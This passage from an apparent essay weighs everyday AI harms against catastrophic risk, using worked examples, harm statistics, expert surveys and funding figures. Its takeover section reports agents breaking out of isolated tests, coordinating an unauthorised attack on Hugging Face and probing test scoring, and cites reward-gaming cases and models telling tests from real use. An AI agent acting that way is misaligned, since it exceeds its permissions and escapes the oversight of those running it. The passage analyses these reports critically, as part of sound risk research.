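But people who die early are also badly off. Parfit distinguishes between being worse off at a particular time and being worse off over a whole life. Someone who dies in a catastrophe at 20 may have had a worse life overall than a poor person who lives to 75. If we also give each death 1.5 times the weight, Programme A's total is 105 and Programme B's is 120. Priority to the worse off therefore supports acting first on an everyday harm only if its victims are worse off than the people a catastrophe would kill.

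### Risks without benefits

Justice may also favour people who bear a risk so that others can benefit. Suppose a chemical plant would save a million customers £10 each but expose each of fifty neighbours to a one-in-100 chance of serious illness. The customers would gain £10 million and the expected harm would be half a case of illness, so a regulator who compared the totals would probably approve the plant. Doctors who run clinical trials usually follow a stricter rule, which is that the risk to each patient must be worth taking for that patient. The plant would fail this test because the neighbours gain nothing from it.

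Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends that policymakers identify who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it, then look for troubling combinations of these roles. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies his method to blockchain technology, highlights people who bear a risk without benefiting or having a say. It also warns that people who decide and benefit but bear little of the risk have an incentive to be reckless.

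AI can also separate the people who bear a risk from those who benefit. When a developer trains a medical system on personal data, the people whose data is used bear the privacy risks, while the system may improve healthcare for others. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) treats this as a problem of distributive justice that goes beyond whether each person consented.

But a strict right not to bear other people's risks would forbid too much, including driving, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, calls it implausible to decide which probabilities of harm are acceptable without considering the benefits. One solution is to allow a risk if it belongs to a fair system that benefits the people exposed to it. Pedestrians may gain nothing from a particular journey, but they benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

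The fairness argument does not always favour everyday harms either. A farmer who has never used AI could die in an AI catastrophe without having shared in the profits or the decisions that led to it. An everyday harm has the stronger claim only if the people at risk from it share less in the benefits than the people at risk from the catastrophe.

### What is lost by waiting

An agent who can eventually deal with both harms only has to decide which to deal with first. The order should depend on how much damage each delay would do.

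Suppose a team can finish one of two projects this year and the other next year. The first is a permanent fix for an everyday harm, which prevents 120 units of harm in each year that it is in place. The second is work to prevent a catastrophe, worth 200 units if the team does it now and 190 if it waits a year. Over the two years, doing the fix first gives:

120 + 120 + 190 = 430

Doing the catastrophe work first gives:

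200 + 120 = 320

The fix should come first because delaying it by a year would lose 120 units, compared with only 10 for delaying the catastrophe work. If the value of the catastrophe work instead fell to 40 units after a year, the ranking would reverse.

| Order | From the fix | From the catastrophe work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix first, if the other work keeps most of its value | 240 | 190 | 430 |
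| Catastrophe work first | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| Fix first, if the other work loses most of its value | 240 | 40 | 280 |

The two orders tie when the catastrophe work is worth 80 units next year, because delaying either task then loses 120 units. The size of the larger harm makes no difference by itself. If the catastrophe work were worth 10,000 units now and 9,990 next year, the fix should still come first, because delaying the catastrophe work would lose only 10 units.

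The main objection is that a postponed project may never happen. The team might lose its funding, or the catastrophe might strike before the project starts. In the original example, suppose the catastrophe work has some chance of being worth nothing next year and is otherwise worth 190. The team should do that work first only if this chance is above about 58%. But if the work is worth 10,000 units now and 9,990 next year, a chance of just over 1% is enough. The amount at stake therefore matters a great deal when a delay could mean losing all of it.

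The calculation also assumes that the team will have time for both projects. If a new everyday harm takes priority every year, the team will never reach the catastrophe work. In that case, it should compare the full value of the projects instead of the harm from a year's delay.

### Irreversible choices and closing windows

Sometimes waiting is valuable because we expect to learn something. Suppose a council could drain a wetland to build houses worth 100 units. The wetland is equally likely to be worth nothing or 180 units, and a survey will show which by next year. Its average value is 90, so a council that had to decide now would build. If the council waits, the houses will be worth only 90, but it can build them if the wetland turns out to be worth nothing and keep the wetland if it is worth 180. Waiting is therefore worth 135 on average.

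Waiting is better here because the council could build the houses later but could not restore the wetland. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher called the advantage of being able to respond to new information "quasi-option value". *Metis AI* (2026) describes their work and adds that an expected-value calculation will underestimate this advantage if it treats the decision as a single choice. The council's calculation included the advantage because it covered what the council would do after the survey.

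Irreversibility is a reason to wait when the action can't be undone, as with draining the wetland. But it can be a reason to act before we know as much as we would like when the harm can't be undone and will happen unless we act. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies deciding when to adopt AI, calls the ability to wait an asset. But it reports that a delay keeps an option open only if the possible loss is limited and there will be a real decision to make later. Someone who waits for proof that a catastrophe is coming may have neither a limit on the loss nor a real decision left to make.

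*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) explains that if a harm spreads quickly through a complex system, an early response based on limited information might stop it, while a later, better-informed response might not work at all. The case for intervening can therefore weaken over time even as the evidence improves.

A deadline is a reason to act only if the work can be finished in time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that many preparations may not be ready if human-level AI arrives as early as some company leaders forecast, between 2026 and 2029. If a training programme for inspectors takes five years and the danger arrives in three, starting today will not help much. The team should look for a faster option, even if it would be less effective than the training given more time.

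The chance to prevent an everyday harm can also expire. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people losing skills as they delegate work to AI. In the model, a society that delegates for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover, because people with almost no skill left learn extremely slowly. The figure is probably too pessimistic for a society that has textbooks and recordings, but gradual skill loss could still be much easier to prevent than to reverse.

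### How a 2026 governance report defines urgency

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sets priorities among AI risks by separating urgency from potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. Consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Together they give four kinds of response:

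| | Limited consequences | Widespread or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test for dangers before deployment and keep ways to intervene |
| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review periodically | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

Of the three senses of urgency we began with, this definition is closest to urgency of timing, since speed and a shrinking window both make delay more harmful. It makes sense to count reversibility separately, because preventing a permanent harm can wait if we could do it equally well next year. Counting harm that is already occurring is harder to justify. Waiting to stop a fraud that costs people £1 million a year does more harm than waiting to address a danger that has not begun, but only if the danger will be just as easy to prevent later.

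The World Internet Conference sets no numerical thresholds and does not explain how to weigh the three parts of urgency against each other. A catastrophe that nobody has yet seen, with little time left to act, would score low on one part and high on another. The report's categories also indicate a type of response, but not how to divide money between responses. A regulator could accept all four categories and still have to choose between hiring fraud investigators and testing new models.

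### Comparative advantage and diminishing returns

A society can work on both harms at once, and its members need not all divide their efforts in the same way. Suppose a health agency and a research institute could each spend a year on either problem, with these results:

| | Everyday harm prevented | Catastrophic harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Health agency | 120 | 60 |
| Research institute | 150 | 300 |

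The institute is better at both kinds of work. If each organisation splits its year equally between them, together they prevent 135 units of everyday harm and 180 of catastrophic harm. But if the agency spends the whole year on everyday harm, the institute can prevent the remaining 15 units in a tenth of its time and spend the rest on catastrophic harm. Together they then prevent the same 135 units of everyday harm and 270 of catastrophic harm.

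The institute and the agency do better by specialising because they have different comparative advantages. For each hour spent on everyday harm, the institute gives up preventing twice as much catastrophic harm, while the agency gives up only half as much. The agency should therefore begin with the everyday harm, even if everyone agrees the catastrophe is worse. This argument doesn't require a common scale for the two harms, since specialising prevents more of one without preventing less of the other.

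Diminishing returns are another reason for a society to do both. Suppose that, by the logarithmic formula from earlier, the ideal division of £100 million is £80 million for preventing catastrophes and £20 million for an everyday harm. If the actual division is £95 million and £5 million, the next pound does nearly five times as much good when spent on the everyday harm as when spent on preventing catastrophes. A donor with £1 million should therefore give all of it to the everyday harm. Splitting the gift 80 to 20, as in the ideal division, would do much less to correct the imbalance.

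If many donors notice the same gap, they may give too much to the everyday harm. Returns become equal after they have given it about £19 million more, and further gifts would then do more good against the catastrophe. Donors therefore need to know what others are doing. Pogge similarly advised Berges that, before deciding what to do about poverty, each person should consider their own abilities and what like-minded people are doing.

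### Dividing effort between moral views

A society might also divide its effort because it does not know which moral view is right. Suppose the public body gives a 10% chance to a view that counts future generations. On that view, Programme B is worth 10,080 lives and Programme A is worth 120. The body gives a 90% chance to Curran's view. On her view, the claims Programme B would meet are irrelevant, and Programme A is worth at least the 20 deaths it would prevent.

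If the body follows the view it finds more likely, it will choose Programme A and ignore a substantial chance that it is making an enormous mistake. If it multiplies each value by the chance that the view is correct, Programme B gets 1,008 and Programme A gets about 30. The body would then follow a view it thinks is probably wrong because the numbers on that view are larger, which resembles fanaticism about small probabilities. The method also assumes that a life has the same value on both views, although neither view provides a way to make that comparison.

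The body could avoid both results by dividing its money in proportion to its confidence in each view. With enough money for ten programmes, it would fund one like Programme B and nine like Programme A. But if further programmes like B work as well as the first, this division would be worth about 11,000 lives on the view that counts future generations, compared with about 100,000 for spending everything on programmes like B. The division is a better compromise if returns diminish quickly, so that spending a tenth of the money on programmes like B does, for example, about half as much good as spending all of it on them.

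A funding body that divides its money in proportion to its confidence in each view would set equal budgets only if it were equally confident in both. Not every donor has to divide their own money. Someone who can fund only one programme can ask which harm receives too little of society's total spending, given their uncertainty, and spend everything on reducing it. A government has more reason to divide its budget, because its spending is large enough to run into diminishing returns and its taxpayers hold different moral views.

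Specialisation is harder to defend if nobody does the remaining work. Some people justify each government's focus on its own citizens as an efficient division of labour. Pogge replies that this is plainly untrue when the arrangement cuts off the poorest people from those best able to protect them. Similarly, if every skilled organisation follows its comparative advantage in preventing catastrophes, the victims of an everyday harm may get no help. A developer whose product has injured people must still compensate them even if its staff are better at catastrophe research, though it can pay someone else to repair the damage.

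## How large and how likely the harms from AI are

We invented the numbers for Programmes A and B to keep the arithmetic simple. Real figures for harm from AI are much less tidy. People who measure everyday harms usually count complaints, survey responses or conversations, which are only loosely related to how many people AI has made worse off. People who estimate catastrophic risks mostly ask experts, and the definition of "catastrophe" varies between studies.

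Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the AI Incident Database lists over 1,000 cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The count alone is a poor guide to the scale of harm, because one entry might be a single car crash and another a hiring tool that screened thousands of people.

### Fraud

The FBI probably has the best count of an everyday harm from AI. Its report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives totals of 22,364 complaints related to AI and nearly $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. For all internet crime, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives totals of just over a million complaints and more than $20 billion in losses, or about half as much per complaint.

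We can compare the AI losses with the totals that IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, gives for three types of fraud. In business email compromise, criminals trick a company into paying them, often by impersonating an executive.

| Type of fraud | Losses linked to AI | All reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | Over $30 million | $3 billion |
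| Romance and confidence | Over $19 million | $929 million |

Complaints that mention AI account for less than 5% of all reported losses. The FBI says this may be an undercount, and many victims probably cannot tell that a voice or message was fake. But a complaint can mention AI even when it contributed little to the fraud, as when a fake investment scheme merely claims to use it.

Neither figure measures how much AI added to the losses. If a criminal would have stolen $30,000 with an ordinary phone call and steals $40,000 with a cloned voice, AI added $10,000 to the loss. If the victim would never have believed the ordinary call, AI added the full $40,000. Nobody has published a count that separates these cases, so the true effect in the United States could be well below $893 million a year or several times higher.

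The worst cases are grave. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family, though the article is about scams in general. A total in dollars doesn't show a difference that matters to a partial aggregator, for whom this man's claim might be relevant to a stranger's death but the claims of people who each lost $50 would not be.

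### Sexual deepfakes

AI's role is clearer in sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people. A skilled photo editor could always make them, but AI tools let a schoolchild do it in minutes.

The charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One in 17 said they had been a victim of deepfake nudes, and one in eight knew somebody who had been targeted while under 18. UNICEF estimated in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims within a year. Surveys like these are more useful than counts of images, because one person can make a thousand images of the same victim. They still miss anyone who doesn't know an image exists.

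The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups AI-generated sexual images with scams, fraud and blackmail. It finds that these harms are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

Some victims have died. CBS News reported in 2025 that a 16-year-old in Kentucky had killed himself after a blackmailer sent him an AI-generated nude image of himself and demanded $3,000. Other victims may suffer only brief embarrassment. We would need to know how many people fall between these extremes to compare the 1.2 million with our 100,000 lesser harms.

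### Automated decisions about benefits and jobs

Computers have wrongly refused or reclaimed benefits on a large scale, but the best-documented case did not involve AI in the modern sense. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government compared people's tax records with the benefits they had received, spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. A man who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then lost his job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, even while he was claiming benefits. A judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Two years later, a royal commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving such debts.

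Robodebt used a simple formula, and it did this damage because officials adopted an unlawful method and applied it to hundreds of thousands of people. A more sophisticated system could repeat the mistake or help to catch it. The case is therefore good evidence of how much harm automated decisions can do, but much weaker evidence of how much harm AI is doing now.

For jobs, the largest number in circulation comes from a lawsuit over alleged discrimination, in which the software company Workday said that employers using its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications. That number doesn't measure harm, because most applicants for any job are rejected, with or without software. To measure the harm, we would have to know how many of the rejected applicants a fair process would have hired, and whether a human recruiter would have treated them any better.

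*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of expert opinion mentioned earlier, quotes an expert who raises the same problem with a medical example. Some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. But the alternative may be an expensive blood test that their insurance does not cover. The formula causes only the deaths that would not have happened with whatever doctors would otherwise have used.

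### Chatbot users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

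OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect because they are rare. If its methods wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary users as suicidal, that would produce 800,000 false alarms, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million.

Even an accurate count would measure only how many people in crisis were talking to a chatbot. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on anybody, we should still expect about 72,000 of its 800 million users to die by suicide in a year, or nearly 1,400 a week. If it raised or lowered the suicide rate among them by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. Nobody yet knows how large the effect is, or even whether it is harmful on average.

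The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and encouraged him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. A court may decide who is right about Raine, but its ruling would not establish the chatbot's average effect. Measuring that would require comparing similar people who did and did not use it. Such a study would be well worth funding, since the plausible range for that effect includes more deaths than Programme A would prevent.

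### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Catastrophes that have not happened cannot be counted, so their size and likelihood have to be estimated. The most detailed recent estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It is a Delphi study, in which researchers question experts several times and let them see each other's anonymous answers and reasons before revising their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

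The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might result by 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, two of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
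| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion |

The experts estimated the probability of catastrophe twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they are, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. In the first case, the average probability was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons.

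| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigation, environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10%. We cannot add these percentages, because one event could belong to several categories.

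### What the experts meant by a catastrophe

The 21.5% includes catastrophes far smaller than human extinction, so it is not the chance of extinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, explains that a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in damage (about $12.50 for each person alive), or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms.

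The levels do not match across areas of harm either. At the average value of $3.76 million per statistical life that we used earlier, $100 billion is equivalent to about 27,000 deaths, far fewer than a million. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when they realised that some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

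The financial threshold also doesn't account for how many people share a loss. If eight billion people each lost $12.50, no one's loss would be worth comparing with a death. If 125,000 people each lost $800,000, like the man in Fortune, many of them would be ruined. Both count as catastrophes on the experts' scale, but only the second comes close to what we have meant by the word, and even then the losses would have to come more or less at once.

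The estimated benefit of mitigation depends on the kind of catastrophe it prevents. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12% would prevent an expected 95,000 deaths if every catastrophe killed exactly a million people, but none if every catastrophe were purely financial. We can't tell from the published percentages where the answer lies between these, or whether some of the catastrophes would kill far more than a million people.

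### How far to trust the percentages

The researchers report a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the 21.5% average. This interval shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth. The experts also disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes.

People who are worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. The researchers could track responses for two of their four recruitment methods, where only 20% of the people invited completed the survey. Experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most. The study cites research on long-range forecasting in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with accurate track records did. These are reasons to shrink the percentages, as we did with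 other rough estimates, but not to treat them as zero.

These results also don't measure the marginal effects that a funder needs to know. The experts did not say what the mitigation would cost, and each may have imagined a different set of policies. The probability fell most for some of the risks that began highest, perhaps because those risks are easier to reduce or just because they had further to fall. The researchers say they ranked the risks by perceived danger, not by the costs and benefits of dealing with them.

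The rankings also depend on the question asked. When the researchers asked all the experts to name the three risks that most concerned them, overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth of 24. It came twentieth when specialists rated its severity. Some experts may care about kinds of harm that the severity scale does not measure.

### Who is exposed and who should act

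The same experts rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They rated AI users and members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks. They rated developers of general-purpose AI as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly through lawsuits and damaged reputations, and companies that supply computing power and data as minimally vulnerable to most of the risks.

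Responsibility followed roughly the opposite pattern. The experts gave governments, regulators and standards bodies high responsibility, as they did developers, and gave users and the public a moderate amount at most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares this to aviation, where passengers die in crashes but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. But airlines face mandatory standards and liability, which are still weak or missing for AI. A developer who slows down to make a system safer bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

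One dissenting expert compared AI to a knife, arguing that if we blame manufacturers for stabbings, they will make only blunt knives. The analogy is more convincing when a user sets out to defraud someone than when a faulty medical system misdiagnoses a patient. The researchers note that disagreements about responsibility are largely moral, so better data would not settle them.

The ratings still suggest that the people who suffer from these harms cannot deal with them adequately by themselves.

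### Forecasts of mass death and extinction

Forecasts that use a stricter definition give much lower probabilities. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is also the death toll in our example. Grey and Segerie use a similar threshold, but they require only that about a tenth of the world's population be affected.

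In the Delphi study, estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe from AI by 2030 ranged from 0.01% among superforecasters, people chosen for their accurate forecasts on other subjects, to 0.35% among specialists in AI risk. For a catastrophe by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the specialists' was 12%. Their medians for human extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%, respectively.

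We can put these forecasts into Programme B by assuming, as before, that it removes one part in 100,000 of the risk.

| Forecast | Chance that 800 million people die | Deaths Programme B prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.8 |
| AI specialists, by 2030 | 0.35% | 28 |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 170 |
| AI specialists, by 2100 | 12% | 960 |

Programme A prevents the equivalent of 120 deaths, so it ranks first on both forecasts for 2030 and second on both forecasts for 2100. The time horizon therefore affects the ranking more than the choice of forecasters does. But the forecasts for 2100 raise Programme B's estimated benefit only if the programme's effect lasts. A programme that reduces the danger from today's systems may do nothing about systems built in 2070.

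The forecasts are also several years old. The institute later reported that the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Leading systems have since done this, according to Bengio and colleagues. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to give their low estimates of danger less weight, although a forecaster who underestimated how quickly AI would improve could still be right that it would not kill 800 million people.

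Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that explains why the numbers vary so much. AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks arrives. Policymakers may commit to measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Tests could miss a dangerous ability because models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models would help, so the precaution was based on limited evidence.

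### The argument that AI will take over

An AI takeover is the route to catastrophe that people dispute most. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), divides the argument into six steps and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that can plan and act (65%).
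2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that share our aims than ones that don't but still seem worth using (40%).
4. Some of the latter will seek power over people in damaging ways (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
6. Losing it will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

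Thorstad focuses on the third and fourth steps. He accepts that AI systems will often have slightly wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But these were simple systems, and a system with slightly wrong goals would not necessarily sacrifice humanity to achieve them.

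Thorstad also thinks that modern language models are less likely to misunderstand us so badly. In a well-known example, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours to speed up its experiments. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and suggested this method, it refused and explained why the method would be wrong. If his doubts led us to cut the fourth probability from 65% to 6.5%, Carlsmith's 5% estimate would fall to about 0.5%. That would still be five times Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure for this century, though the two estimates cover different periods and outcomes.

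The weak point in Thorstad's reply is that a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently during a long task. Events in 2026 showed how large that gap can be. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

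These incidents show that developers can lose control of agents they believe they have contained, and that many agents can cooperate on something nobody authorised. They make Carlsmith's third step more believable and are evidence against relying on a model's predictions of its own behaviour. They are much weaker evidence for his last three steps. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was being scored, which is very different from seeking permanent power over humanity. The tests also required the agents to hack something.

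We should therefore raise our estimate of how likely a takeover is somewhat, but it is hard to say by how much. Break-ins like these would be likely if more capable agents were going to escape for good, but also fairly likely if developers were going to learn from them and build better controls.

### When everyday harms become catastrophic

The Delphi experts thought everyday harms could also become catastrophic. Even with pragmatic mitigation, they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, including familiar ones such as fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy.

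Part of the explanation is the low financial threshold. At the FBI's figure of $893 million a year, AI-related fraud in the United States would cost about $4.5 billion over five years, which counts only as "severe". But reported losses from all internet crime there exceed $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. If AI played a part in nearly all of it, and the experts added up the losses over the whole period, fraud would count as a catastrophe even if no single scam were worse than today's. We would still call this an everyday harm, because the total would come from many separate losses, not one event.

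In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how smaller harms from AI could themselves lead to catastrophe. She calls the usual kind of risk decisive, because a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms make each other worse and gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Her main scenario doesn't require a power-seeking AI; it involves manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of people's rights spreading together.

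Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year of a severe shock, such as a war or a financial crisis, and that one in 1,000 of these shocks leads to collapse when people trust their institutions. If years of fraud and fake news erode that trust, and one in 100 shocks then leads to collapse, the yearly chance of collapse rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. This happens even though shocks are no more common and no single scam made a noticeable difference.

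The Delphi study cites a related argument that ordinary people have power partly because governments and companies need their work and consent. If AI can replace workers, soldiers and officials, a strike or a refusal to cooperate puts much less pressure on those institutions. Each replacement might be harmless or even welcome on its own, so a society could lose these protections without anyone deciding to give them up.

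Small harms can make a society more resistant if people learn from them in time, so they do not automatically accumulate. People who lose money to a cloned voice may warn their friends, banks may delay suspicious payments, and courts may refund an unlawful debt. To support Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, we would need evidence that the harms are arriving faster than institutions can repair the damage, and that damage in one area makes it harder to repair in another, neither of which can be shown by counting victims.

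If she is right, preventing everyday harms also prevents some catastrophic harm, but the extra benefit may be small. In our example, if each of the 100,000 towns funded a programme like A, together they could prevent ten billion lesser harms. Suppose this also reduced the risk that 800 million people will die from 1% to 0.9%. That would prevent 800,000 deaths in expectation, or eight per town, and raise Programme A's total only from 120 to 128. Programmes like A would match Programme B's effect on the catastrophe only if preventing the everyday harms removed the entire risk.

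The benefit would be larger if the towns chose the harms that most weaken institutions, but these may not be the worst for their victims. A campaign of fake election news might do more lasting damage to a country than a sexual deepfake of a teenager seen by a few classmates, but the teenager could have a much stronger claim to help.

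## Whether everyday AI harms are neglected, and whether concern with catastrophe is the cause

Critics of the debate about AI catastrophe often claim both that everyday harms from AI receive too little effort and that concern about catastrophe is the reason. The first claim could be true without the second. For example, if victims of deepfakes get little help because the police are short of staff, they would not get more even if everybody stopped worrying about extinction.

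### Money, staff and law

Charitable funding is the easiest kind of effort to compare. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety, the field that works mainly on catastrophic risks. Its estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, over half of it from Coefficient Giving. Together the funders have about 140 full-time-equivalent staff for this work. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* quotes an estimate of only $9 million for 2017, so the field has grown very quickly.

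Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, has promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year on average, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). This is the main funding figure for everyday concerns. The coalition's first $18 million pays for work such as public education about AI, policy research and journalism, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*.

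By these figures, catastrophic risks receive about 18 times as much money in 2026 as everyday concerns. Both totals are rough. The total for catastrophic risks may count some money twice, because funders give to each other. It also includes some money for everyday concerns, since the OpenAI Foundation's programme covers AI's effects on young people. The total for everyday concerns leaves out whatever the ten foundations give separately.

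More importantly, it leaves out everyone who deals with everyday harms as part of their ordinary work. Banks try to stop fraud whether or not the fraudster used AI, and police, courts and schools handle many of the other cases. There seems to be no estimate of how much these institutions spend on harms from AI. The figures therefore show that philanthropists spend much less on everyday AI harms than on catastrophic risks, but not that society as a whole does.

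Lawmakers have not obviously prioritised catastrophic risks over everyday harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, also point to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, though President Trump later revoked it. These examples are old, and counting laws would not show how well they are enforced.

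Experts' concerns are spread across everyday and catastrophic harms. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked all its experts for the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8% chose the top answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Disinformation came third, with 22.1%, just ahead of AI with dangerous capabilities.

### Neglected compared with what?

A harm can receive much less money than another and still not be neglected, if it is also much smaller. By the logarithmic formula from earlier, if catastrophic risk receives 18 times as much money as everyday harms and the two problems are equally tractable, the next pound does more good against everyday harms as long as they are more than an eighteenth as large as catastrophic risk.

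We can try this with the forecasts for 2030. The superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI kills 800 million people, which amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. Everyday harms over the same period would therefore need to be as bad as about 4,400 deaths, or 4.4 million of the lesser harms that Programme A prevents. UNICEF's estimate of 1.2 million child victims of deepfakes in one year in only 11 countries suggests they could easily be that bad. But the AI specialists gave a 0.35% chance, which raises the requirement to about 156,000 deaths, or 156 million lesser harms, and it is much harder to say whether everyday harms are that large.

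The result also depends on leaving out spending by the banks and the police. If they already spend $2 billion a year on harms from AI, everyday harms receive more money than catastrophic risks, and additional money does more good against everyday harms only if they are the larger problem. Anyone arguing that everyday harms are neglected should therefore find out how much existing institutions do about them and how many victims still get no help.

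Both causes may be neglected compared with AI itself. Swoboda and colleagues cite $25.2 billion of investment in generative AI in 2023. That figure is probably far too low for 2026, but it is still about 13 times the $1.95 billion that the two causes receive together. A person could reasonably think that both deserve more money and that neither should get it at the other's expense.

### The distraction argument

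The claim that concern about catastrophe is to blame has three premises:

1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Concern about catastrophe uses up some that would otherwise have gone to everyday harms.
3. The victims of everyday harms are worse off as a result.

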